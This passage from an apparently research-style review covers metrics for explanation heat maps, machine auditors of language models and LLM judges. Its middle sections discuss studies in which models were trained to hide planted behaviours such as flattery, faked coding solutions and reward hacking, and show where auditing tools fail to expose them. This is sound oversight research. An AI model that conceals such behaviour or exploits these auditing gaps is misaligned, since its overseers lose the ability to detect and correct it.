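Off-target leakage measures how much the scores of other regions change when the evaluator removes the pixels that supposedly explain one region. None of the tests described so far measures this. In this invented example, two heat maps for the same rider each highlight 10% of the image. The table gives each region's average score for its own class.

| Region | Original image | Map A's pixels removed | Map B's pixels removed |
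|---|---|---|---|
| Rider (the target) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Bicycle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Road | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Building | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Map A scores better on deletion, with a fall of 0.70 against map B's 0.55. But its leakage, the average absolute change in the other three regions, is (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.15)/3 = 0.35, whereas map B's is 0.03. Map A may highlight pixels whose removal disrupts the network's output everywhere, in which case it explains little about the rider in particular.

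However, high leakage doesn't prove that a map is wrong. If the network uses the bicycle to recognise the rider, a faithful map has to highlight the bicycle, and removing those pixels will lower the bicycle's score. A fairer calculation would leave out any region that lost pixels. If all of map A's pixels lay on the rider and the bicycle, the average change for the road and the building would still be 0.225, and the bicycle couldn't explain that change directly.

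### Context explanations and a known bias

Hoyer and colleagues, who created grid saliency, and Gipiškis and colleagues both describe it as the first method to extend heat maps beyond classification. Its main purpose was to show which surroundings a network depends on. For a context explanation, the method leaves the object intact, blanks everything else, and searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the original score. If the network needs no context, the map can be empty. In one photograph, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and the map highlighted the surroundings responsible. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the context, the network labelled the cow correctly.

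Examples like this are easy to choose after the fact, so Hoyer and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew the right answer. Each 64-by-64-pixel image showed a handwritten digit on a background with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In the biased versions, one digit always appeared with a particular texture, which could be in either half. That texture sometimes appeared with other digits under the weak bias, but never under the strong bias.

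They first checked that the networks had learned the bias, because a bias in the training data doesn't guarantee one in the network, and a faithful heat map should show only the network's bias. Networks trained on biased images segmented the affected digit markedly worse on unbiased ones. They then computed how much of the map's brightness outside the digit fell in the half with the biased texture. Each half covers about half the background, so guessing would score roughly 0.5. Grid saliency scored above 0.9 under both biases, and three gradient-based methods scored about 0.5.

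One of the three, Integrated Gradients, did respond strongly to the biased digit, but it also responded strongly to unbiased digits, so a user would have to find a threshold to separate them. The result is good evidence that grid saliency can locate a simple texture bias in one half of an image. Real scenes contain many overlapping cues, and the study had no known correct explanations to compare with for those scenes.

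### Whether the metrics agree

Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2025), in *XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation*, applied several tests to the same heat maps. They used six methods related to Grad-CAM to make the maps for a network that finds buildings in overhead images from the WHU Building dataset. On the original images, the network found 93.58% of building pixels. The table shows how many percentage points this figure fell in three tests, with a brightness threshold of 0.4.

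| Method | Highlighted pixels removed (larger fall is better) | Only highlighted pixels kept (smaller fall is better) | Highlighted pixels and all true buildings kept (smaller fall is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 44.53 | 18.79 | 7.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.46 | 44.60 | 32.27 |
| Ablation-CAM | 7.96 | 42.46 | 34.99 |
| XGrad-CAM | 7.94 | 40.69 | 35.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.90 | 38.78 | 35.86 |
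| Eigen-CAM | 4.62 | 46.12 | 30.41 |

Score-CAM comes first in every column, and Hammoud and colleagues recommend it. The order of the other methods varies between tests. The four methods in the middle of the removal ranking appear in reverse order when only highlighted pixels remain, and Eigen-CAM is last in two tests and second in the third. The rankings from the second and third columns agree on the order of only 5 of the 15 pairs of methods.

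Some of this instability is probably noise. The pixel counts behind the percentages add up to a single image of 512 by 512 pixels, so they are either averages or results for one image. They have no measure of spread, so the difference between 7.90 and 7.96 can't be distinguished from noise. Score-CAM's lead is much larger, but it could arise if Score-CAM highlights more pixels at the chosen threshold, because it would then remove more in the first test and keep more in the other two. The perturbation ratio corrects for area, but none of these three tests does.

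### Dummy maps and reliability checks

Larger tests of the metrics themselves come from image classification. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 metrics on nine real explanation methods and three dummies that do not depend on the network: random noise, an edge filter and a blurred spot in the centre of the image. A faithfulness metric should rank all three dummies last, but none did so consistently across the networks and the two image collections.

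Random noise ranked well on two removal metrics for one of the networks, ResNet-50. Another metric measures whether the class probability keeps rising as the evaluator adds pixels of increasing importance. It ranked the blurred spot best on one collection and worst on the other. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central spot may do well even though it doesn't depend on the network, but that wouldn't explain why noise ranked well.

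Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a different check from psychological testing, where researchers also lack a right answer, so they check whether repeated measurements agree. They treated each image as a rater that scores all the explanation methods. A reliable metric should rank the methods in a similar order on different images. They also checked whether different methods score poorly on the same images, and whether metrics meant to measure the same property give similar scores. They concluded that saliency metrics can be unreliable and inconsistent, and that rankings of methods based on them can be untrustworthy.

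Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) obtained better results with a more controlled test in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the target class, and measured the share of a map's positive values that fell on those two. They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. For ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on squares that mixed cats with sports cars and 0.71 on 10,000 squares drawn from a thousand classes. For a smaller network, VGG11, the highest alpha was below 0.6.

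An evaluator could reasonably use such a metric to choose a method for a given network, but would have to repeat the test for each new network. Agreement also doesn't establish that the metric measures the right thing. Fresz and colleagues note that a map with one relevant pixel could get a perfect score without being useful to anyone.

All three studies tested classifiers. Segmentation metrics require further choices, such as which region to explain and how to combine its scores, so there is little reason to assume they are more reliable.

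### The objection that masked images are unfamiliar

When an evaluator blacks out part of a photograph, the network receives an image unlike any in its training data. Its score may fall because the hidden pixels mattered or because the black patches themselves disrupt its prediction, and the evaluator can't tell which from the deletion test.

Hammoud and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is serious for segmentation. On the original images, the network wrongly labelled 1.4% of the non-building area as building. When only the highlighted pixels remained, it labelled between 40% and 73% of that area as building, depending on the heat map. When a network labels this much of a masked-out background as building, its output isn't trustworthy evidence about which pixels it normally uses. When the highlighted pixels were removed and the background was kept, this error was at most 2.7%.

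Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of fill matters, using a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. With black fill, the areas under the deletion curves for six versions of explanation methods ranged from 0.346 to 0.358, and removing pixels at random gave 0.355. With three classes, a network that has lost all useful information would average about 0.33, so the black patches seem to have destroyed the prediction almost at once, regardless of their location. Grad-CAM scored best with white fill, and Gradient Attention Rollout scored best with black. The network classified only 57% of test scans correctly, so the exact ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

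Stassin and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the choice of fill on ordinary photographs. Two different fills sometimes produced almost unrelated rankings of methods, with correlations below 0.2, for a metric that removes individual pixels, but the correlations stayed above 0.85 for one that removes square patches. The researchers recommend repeating every test with several fills.

Researchers have proposed three remedies. One is to remove the highlighted pixels from the training images as well and retrain the network, so that it learns from images with gaps. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark of this type in which several explanation methods did about as well as random rankings. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and it produces a different network from the one whose outputs the reviewer has to accept or reject. The outline of a gap can also reveal what was removed, which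 would be a particular problem in segmentation, where the outline is most of the answer.

Another remedy fills the gap with plausible content, so the image resembles the training data. The score then depends partly on the fill. If a program replaces a hidden pedestrian with road, the pedestrian score should fall. But if it reconstructs a pedestrian from the visible shoes, the score may hardly change, which would make the heat map look unfaithful.

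The third remedy works for transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. An evaluator can block selected patches from attention, which removes them from the computation without painting over them. When Poolpol and colleagues did this, random removal scored 0.512 and the explanation methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417, a much clearer separation than with black fill. They consider it the most principled option. It does not apply to purely convolutional networks such as the standard U-Net, and the transformer still has to work from an incomplete image.

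### What the scores reveal about human auditing

None of the segmentation studies described here measured human auditing. Hoyer, Hasany, Hammoud and their colleagues computed scores and inspected examples, but they did not give reviewers the heat maps and count the errors the reviewers found. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a similar pattern more widely. Most papers that evaluate segmentation maps qualitatively print them side by side and leave the judgment to the reader, and studies that survey experts usually ask between two and five. For classifiers, by contrast, Gipiškis and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,150 participants.

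Hasany and colleagues came closest to the question by asking whether heat maps contain information about errors. They trained a second program to predict, from features of MiSuRe's maps, whether a segmentation of an organ was correct. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen correct segmentation above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the program scored 0.98 for the left kidney and 0.72 for the pancreas. Accuracy for the pancreas was still 0.98, presumably because nearly all the pancreas cases fell into one group. A person looking at one map might not see the patterns that the program learned from hundreds of labelled maps.

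The Cityscapes results of Hoyer and colleagues show why this could be hard. They measured how much of the brightness in the context maps each type of surrounding accounted for. Bicycles accounted for 22% and buildings for 11% when riders were labelled correctly, compared with 10% and 24% when riders were mislabelled as persons. These figures differ clearly, but a reviewer who sees the label "person" has to compare the map with those of correctly labelled persons, where bicycles accounted for 3% and buildings for 22%. The building figures are then almost the same, and only the extra bicycle brightness hints at the mistake.

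## Tests with known answers and machine auditors

Most of the heat-map studies had no correct answer to compare with, and none had a reader looking for errors. In tests that have both, the experimenter plants a fault or measures a fact, gives an auditor the explanation, and counts how often the auditor gets the right answer. Hoyer and colleagues planted a known answer with their textured digits, but they scored the heat maps by formula instead of giving them to an auditor. In the studies below, the auditor is a language model, so experimenters can repeat the same test thousands of times.

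### Measuring uplift

An auditor may find the truth without any help, so the quantity of interest is uplift, the auditor's success with the explanation minus its success without it.

Suppose an agent writes a report with 40 claims about its results, and an experimenter alters 10 of them to make them false. An auditing model reads the report along with an explanation, such as a summary of the agent's log. It flags 12 claims, 9 of which are among the altered ones. Precision is 9/12 = 0.75, recall is 9/10 = 0.90, and F1 is 0.82. Without the explanation, the same model also flags 12 claims but gets only 6 right, for an F1 of 0.55. The uplift is 0.27. A model that flagged all 40 claims would have perfect recall and an F1 of 0.40.

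Some of the three flags counted as wrong may be correct. If the agent made real mistakes in the other 30 claims that the experimenter didn't know about, catching one would lower the auditor's measured precision.

The score also depends heavily on how the experimenter makes the false versions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested written descriptions of a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A monitoring model compared the true description of an activation with alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the monitor chose the true description in all 320 comparisons, which on its own would suggest that the descriptions were nearly perfect. When the alternatives were fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four false claims, the monitor chose correctly only 56% to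 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Hidden behaviours planted in models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used the uplift design to compare tools for investigating a whole model, whose behaviour is spread over far more conversations than anyone could read. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, and others appear only when a particular subject comes up. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, half on conversations that displayed the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

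The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a separate model judged whether any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each target model.

| What the investigator could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
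| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus responses steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus automated text completion | 58.0% |

An auditing program called Petri ran about 318 test conversations with each model, and a judge rated them. The investigator could then read the judge's summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations, and could also open the full conversations. These summaries are the closest thing here to an explanation of a large output.

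These summaries helped investigators recognise some behaviours but made them less likely to recognise others. In 41 of 64 runs, investigators with the summaries recognised that a model gave in to mistaken users, up from 17 with chat alone. But they recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the model a chance to commit serious sabotage, so many other behaviours have little chance to appear. The summaries could therefore describe every conversation accurately and still omit what the investigator needed.

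The overall fall of 4.6 points may be noise, because the 16 runs on each model are not independent. If the correlation between runs on the same model were 0.3, the 896 runs would carry about as much information as 163 independent runs, and a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The 22.5-point gain from the best tool is too large to dismiss as noise.

That tool gives the investigator samples of the target's writing, without explaining them. A helper model writes many varied openings, and the target continues each one as plain text. The success rates were 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may well reveal it when asked to continue a document, so much of the gain probably comes from how the experimenters planted the behaviour. On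 the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none added more than 2.1 points.

The scoring is also generous. One correct guess in ten counts as success, and there is no penalty for the nine wrong ones, so a successful run can have a precision of 0.1. A person acting on the results would have to follow up all ten guesses.

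### Informative tools that fail to help

Full investigations take a lot of resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues also developed two less demanding proxy scores for designing tools. For one, a model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses. For the other, a judge that already knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence. Tools that did well on these scores often failed to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

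Investigators often neglect a useful tool or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered a plain version of text completion, the investigator never tried it. The automated version reliably exposed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but investigators given the plain version found them in only about 15% of runs.

A tool can also distract investigators from work that would have succeeded. Investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty, which adjusts the model's activations to make its answers more honest, did more damage because the steered models often reported having faults they didn't have, and investigators pursued these false leads.

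Finally, recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer from the evidence. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool that lists active concepts inside the network showed concepts related to competitive programming, a clear clue to anyone who knows the behaviour. The investigators asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this, but investigators misread it as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

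This last reason applies to any explanation that somebody scores with hindsight. A description of a diff may seem to point straight to a bug if the engineer reading it already knows which line contains the bug, but a reviewer who doesn't know has to notice the same sentence among a dozen others and think of the right test. Some of the gap may be specific to this investigator, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

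### Measuring causes instead of planting them

Planting a behaviour gives the experimenter a known answer but makes the test artificial. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead measure what causes behaviours that nobody planted. Their method, CHIVE, relies on counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict what the model would do if the input were different.

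Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed this measure in 2023 for yes-or-no questions. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues extended it to longer outputs in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025). They found that models' explanations helped readers predict news summaries but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions. These tests don't always include a baseline, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) added one by comparing people's and models' predictions before and after they saw the explanation.

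CHIVE takes prompts mainly from real conversations with chatbots and collects 30 responses to each. An investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. A classifier then checks for that behaviour by answering a yes-or-no question about each response separately. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and compares the rate of "yes" answers before and after. It repeats this roughly 10 to 15 times with different edits.

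Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 explanations of a short program. The function's parameters were called `max` and `min`. When the investigator renamed only the parameters, to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 explanations, so the original names had caused nearly all of the errors.

A model then selects up to four experiments from each investigation, and each becomes a claim that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims in between. The renaming shifted the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true.

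The wide gap protects against sampling noise. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two batches of 30 responses can still differ by about 25 percentage points by chance. Karvonen and colleagues also reran each edit and kept the claims that held up, roughly 90% of them. The false claims are reasonably hard to reject because they come from edits the investigator considered worth trying.

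### Three tools without uplift

The final set for Gemma had 1,294 claims. A predicting model read the conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In other conditions, it could also call a tool that reads Gemma's activations, with a limit of five calls. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations in words; a natural language autoencoder, which describes each activation in free-form text; and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into labelled concepts. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling true claims from false ones.

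| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result by varying the number of calls, testing a second target model, and running Claude Fable 5 overnight to optimise the prompts and settings, but the tools still didn't improve the predictions.

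The tools reversed between 8% and 16% of the predictor's answers, so the predictor did not ignore them. But their output rarely contained the information needed to answer the question. It usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, without connecting them. Among 479 true claims, a judge found only 3 for which the autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour.

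Weaker clues were more common, but the predictor could mostly get the same information from the conversation. At least one supporting clue appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Using the clues along with the conversation improved the score by 0.001 over using the conversation alone.

The tools also changed the kind of error Claude Opus 4.8 made. With the autoencoder's descriptions, it more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. An auditor who cares most about missed causes would be worse off with the descriptions, even though the overall score hardly changed.

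In one of the failures, plausible descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a well-known streamer. Gemma had copied the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although the experiment had shown that it did. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

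### Why planted behaviours give better results

The same kinds of tools have done well in tests with planted behaviours. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an investigation of a deliberately misaligned model in which agents given the autoencoder found the root cause more often than agents with baseline tools.

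Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours stand out. If researchers train a model to conceal a secret word, that word may show up in its activations when it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator only has to look for a word that is out of place. A natural behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt. If a model is reading a program that uses the names `max` and `min`, for example, those names are expected in its activations, and finding them there reveals nothing unusual.

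The detailed results in AuditBench reduce the conflict. The five tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. They changed success by less than a point on conversation-trained models with the same milder training, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the two groups with the stronger training. The average gain over the four groups is about zero. So even with planted behaviours, the tools helped mainly where the training used to plant the behaviour had left it easiest to find.

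Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, directly tested the effect of planting quirks. They gave small models three harmless quirks using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each method produced a given quirk about equally often. They then trained other models to imitate the outputs of these models. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the imitators. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the unnatural style of the original training data leaves traces that the imitators don't inherit. The ranking of training methods also changed from quirk to quirk, so results from a test built with one recipe are weak evidence about tests built with another.

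Planted bugs in a diff could have the same weakness. If an experimenter reverses a condition in one file, the changed line may clash with the surrounding code, and a description might mention it for that reason. The Bun regression involving `debug_assert!` came from the translation itself, and the faulty line looked almost identical to the original.

The kind of question probably matters too. AuditBench's questions are about what a model tends to do, while CHIVE's are about what it would do if the prompt were different. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a test of the second kind without planting anything in the model. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its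 answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the autoencoder's description whether the mark had influenced the answer.

Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder in several ways, and its scores rose on most of their other tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would do in other circumstances, in which case describing them better wouldn't help. The evidence for this is mixed, because scores also didn't improve on guessing the age of a blog's author, a test that doesn't involve altered prompts.

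The tools may also have contributed less to published successes than it appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how their autoencoder helped trace unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues described this and three other cases from the same paper to two older models, without giving the causes. In every case, both models named the cause within three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Without a baseline, readers of a case study can't tell how much the tool added to what a good investigator would have guessed.

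### Auditors that react to extra context

The uplift calculation assumes that any change in success comes from the content of the explanation. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, give reason to doubt this. They used Petri, in which an auditing model invents scenarios to provoke a behaviour in another model, and varied the background material the auditing model received. In the tests for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, three judges rated each conversation from 1 to 10. Each cell in the table gives the mean rating over about 20 conversations.

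| Auditor and target | No extra material | A real codebase | Logs of the target on a related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The target model is the same across each row, yet Grok 4.5 appears to show almost none of the behaviour in one condition and a great deal of it in another. The increase in the last column apparently came more from telling auditors what behaviour to provoke than from giving them evidence about the target. When Slater and colleagues removed the target's logs and supplied only the abstract of the paper that introduced the related test, most of the increase remained.

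The effects also depended on the set-up. When Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking, the logs no longer raised the scores, while codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs. For sycophancy and for compliance with harmful instructions, neither kind of material had a consistent effect.

This experiment measured how well auditors provoke a behaviour, which is a different skill from reading an explanation. But an uplift experiment can go wrong in the same way, because the group with the explanation also gets extra text and hints about what to look for. A fairer control group would get something similar in form but without the relevant content, such as an explanation of a different output. Neither AuditBench nor CHIVE included such a group. In the experiment by Slater and colleagues, the abstract served as this kind of control, and it changed the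 interpretation of their largest effect.

### A machine as a stand-in for a human reader

The great advantage of machine auditors is that experimenters can run them again. Testing AuditBench's 13 tool configurations took 11,648 investigations. Human teams could not have done nearly that many, and experimenters can't reuse a team that has learned the answer. CHIVE's labels come from counting responses, at a cost of about two dollars per investigation, rather than from anyone's opinion of whether an explanation sounds right. However, CHIVE relies on a classifier to recognise the behaviour in each response, just as AuditBench relies on one to match guesses to the planted answer.

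It is less clear that a machine uses an explanation as a person would. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test cases, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7. They could already predict many of the classifier's mistakes, and explanations added little.

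In one comparison, one method explained the class "dentist" with words about teeth and dentistry, and another method explained it with words about professors and scholarship, but their average scores were identical. When Poché and colleagues hid the class names to force the models to use the explanations, the "explanation" that scored highest was one that revealed the hidden names.

The benefit also depends on which model is reading. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong. A person could resemble either the weak or the strong models, and neither AuditBench nor CHIVE included human auditors for comparison.

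The biggest difference between CHIVE and audits of large outputs may be how much the auditor can read. CHIVE used mostly short conversations, with prompts of at most 8,000 characters in its main source, and the predictor saw each conversation in full. A tool that only repeated what was in the conversation could add nothing. A faithful summary of a 13-million-token log also repeats what is in the log, but a reviewer with only an afternoon may need it because they can't read the whole log.

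## How closely automated judges match human labels

A machine auditor's findings can be checked against a planted fault or a measured cause. An automated judge only has to give a verdict on what it reads, so developers can use one on outputs for which nobody knows the right answer. In those cases, the main evidence that its verdicts are right is how often they match people's.

### Building a judge for a large output

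A judge starts from a rubric, a written list of what to check and how to score it. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) used 133 tasks with a total of 1,123 rubric criteria to test agents that operate phone apps.

Giving a model the rubric that human raters used may not bring its ratings closer to theirs. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave nine people a description of each point on a five-point scale for rating summaries of code. When they added the same descriptions to the prompt of GPT-4-turbo, their best judge, its agreement with the people fell on all three criteria in both programming languages. Step-by-step reasoning has also had mixed results. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that it raised GPT-4's correlation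 with developers from 0.64 to 0.78 when rating how well a message explains the reason for a change, but made almost no difference when rating how well the message describes the change.

If the output is too long for one prompt, the developer has to split it or extract the relevant parts. A judge of a log summary needs two passes. The first checks for false claims by retrieving the log steps relevant to each claim. The second checks for omissions by listing the important events in each section of the log and looking for them in the summary. But a judge that reads one piece at a time can't detect a fault spread across several pieces, such as the divided ransomware attack described earlier.

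The judge should cite the steps or lines behind each verdict so that a person can check it quickly. Citations also expose invented evidence, since a simple program can at least confirm that a quoted line exists. Crupi and colleagues examined cases in which models had rejected correct code. The most common cause, at 33%, was that the model had criticised statements that weren't in the code or missed features that were present.

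Developers often run a judge several times or combine several judges. Zeng and colleagues averaged three runs. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWE-Judge, which gives one model several procedures. The model can score the work directly, reconsider its first score, compare the work with a correct reference, write tests and estimate whether the work would pass them, or list the reference's essential properties and check the work for them. SWE-Judge tries 57 combinations of these procedures on ten human-labelled examples and keeps the best one.

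The last step is to compare the judge with human labels on examples not used to design it. Ten examples are very few for choosing among 57 combinations, because a correlation measured on ten examples has a standard error of roughly 0.3. Zeng and colleagues chose their prompt on 400 messages written by developers, then tested it on 400 new, generated messages for the same code changes.

### Word overlap and embeddings

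Researchers have long scored descriptions of code by comparing them with one written by a developer, and most still do. Of the 29 studies that Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) reviewed in *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, 22 report at least one metric based on shared words.

BLEU counts how many of the generated text's word sequences, usually one to four words long, also appear in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, and combines precision and recall. CIDEr gives more weight to rarer word sequences. BERTScore and SBERT instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

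A weakness of all these metrics is that they never use the code. In one case from Zeng and colleagues, a developer wrote "Remove duplicated assignment" and a model wrote "Remove redundant GcsClient instantiation". The messages mean much the same but share only the word "Remove". A made-up message, "Add duplicated assignment", would share two of its three words with the developer's but describe the opposite change.

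Zeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on 200 Python and 200 Java code changes. Three language models wrote the messages and were told to write a fifth of them badly so that quality would vary. Six developers with over five years' experience gave each message two scores from 0 to 4, one for how well it described what changed and one for how well it explained why. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the developers' average score. The last column covers only the 236 changes whose reference message the developers had rated highly.

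| Metric | What changed | Why it changed | What changed, good references only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| CIDEr | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| SBERT | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Better references bring METEOR closer to developers' judgments, but the two still differ. The researchers looked for strong disagreements and found 101 messages that developers had placed in the top 30% and METEOR in the bottom 30%, but only one with the reverse pattern. The most common reason, in 45 cases, was that a change can be described well in more than one way. For example, a developer might describe a new option by what users can now do, while a model might generate a message about which function gained a parameter.

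Embeddings don't fix this, and both embedding metrics did worse than METEOR on these messages. GPT-4 probably did better largely because it had the diff. The other metrics compare a message only with the reference, so even refined versions couldn't catch a false claim that the reference doesn't address.

Some studies in the review by Farjana and colleagues found that word-overlap scores rose along with human ratings, but several of these compared whole methods rather than individual descriptions. A method with a higher average BLEU score may well produce better descriptions even if BLEU is nearly useless for judging any single description. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular description needs a score that is accurate for that description.

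### Whether a judge is as good as another person

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 comes close to human-level evaluation, because its correlations resemble those between pairs of developers, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 for what changed. However, the comparison favours GPT-4. Its score is an average of three runs, and the researchers compared it with the average of six people, which is a much less noisy target than one person. If any two people correlate at r, a new person should correlate with the average of k people at about

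r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

On whether a message describes the change, pairs of developers correlated at 0.67, so a seventh developer should correlate at 0.79 with the average of the six. GPT-4's correlation was well below that, at 0.65, so a seventh developer would probably have been a better judge. On whether a message explains why the change was made, pairs correlated at about 0.7, so a seventh developer should reach 0.81, and GPT-4 came close at 0.78.

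Crupi and colleagues tested five models as judges of 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions. The functions' developers wrote some of the summaries, and the same five models wrote the rest. Nine people rated the summaries, with three rating each one. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, and the figures for GPT-4-turbo compare its ratings with the median of the three human ratings.

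| Criterion | Between people: Java | Between people: Python | GPT-4-turbo and people: Java | GPT-4-turbo and people: Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Content adequacy, the extent to which a summary covers the information in the code, is the criterion that comes closest to measuring omissions. GPT-4-turbo did best on it, while GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 0.18 and 0.17. The three versions of CodeLlama, a family of smaller open models, were at or below chance. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current judge can do, but they still show that even the best of them agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

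Another result in Farjana and colleagues' review suggests that omissions are harder to judge than some other defects. In a study of summaries of 25 C and C++ functions, GPT-4o agreed with experts 94.6% of the time on whether a summary was trivial, but only 72% of the time on whether it was sufficient.

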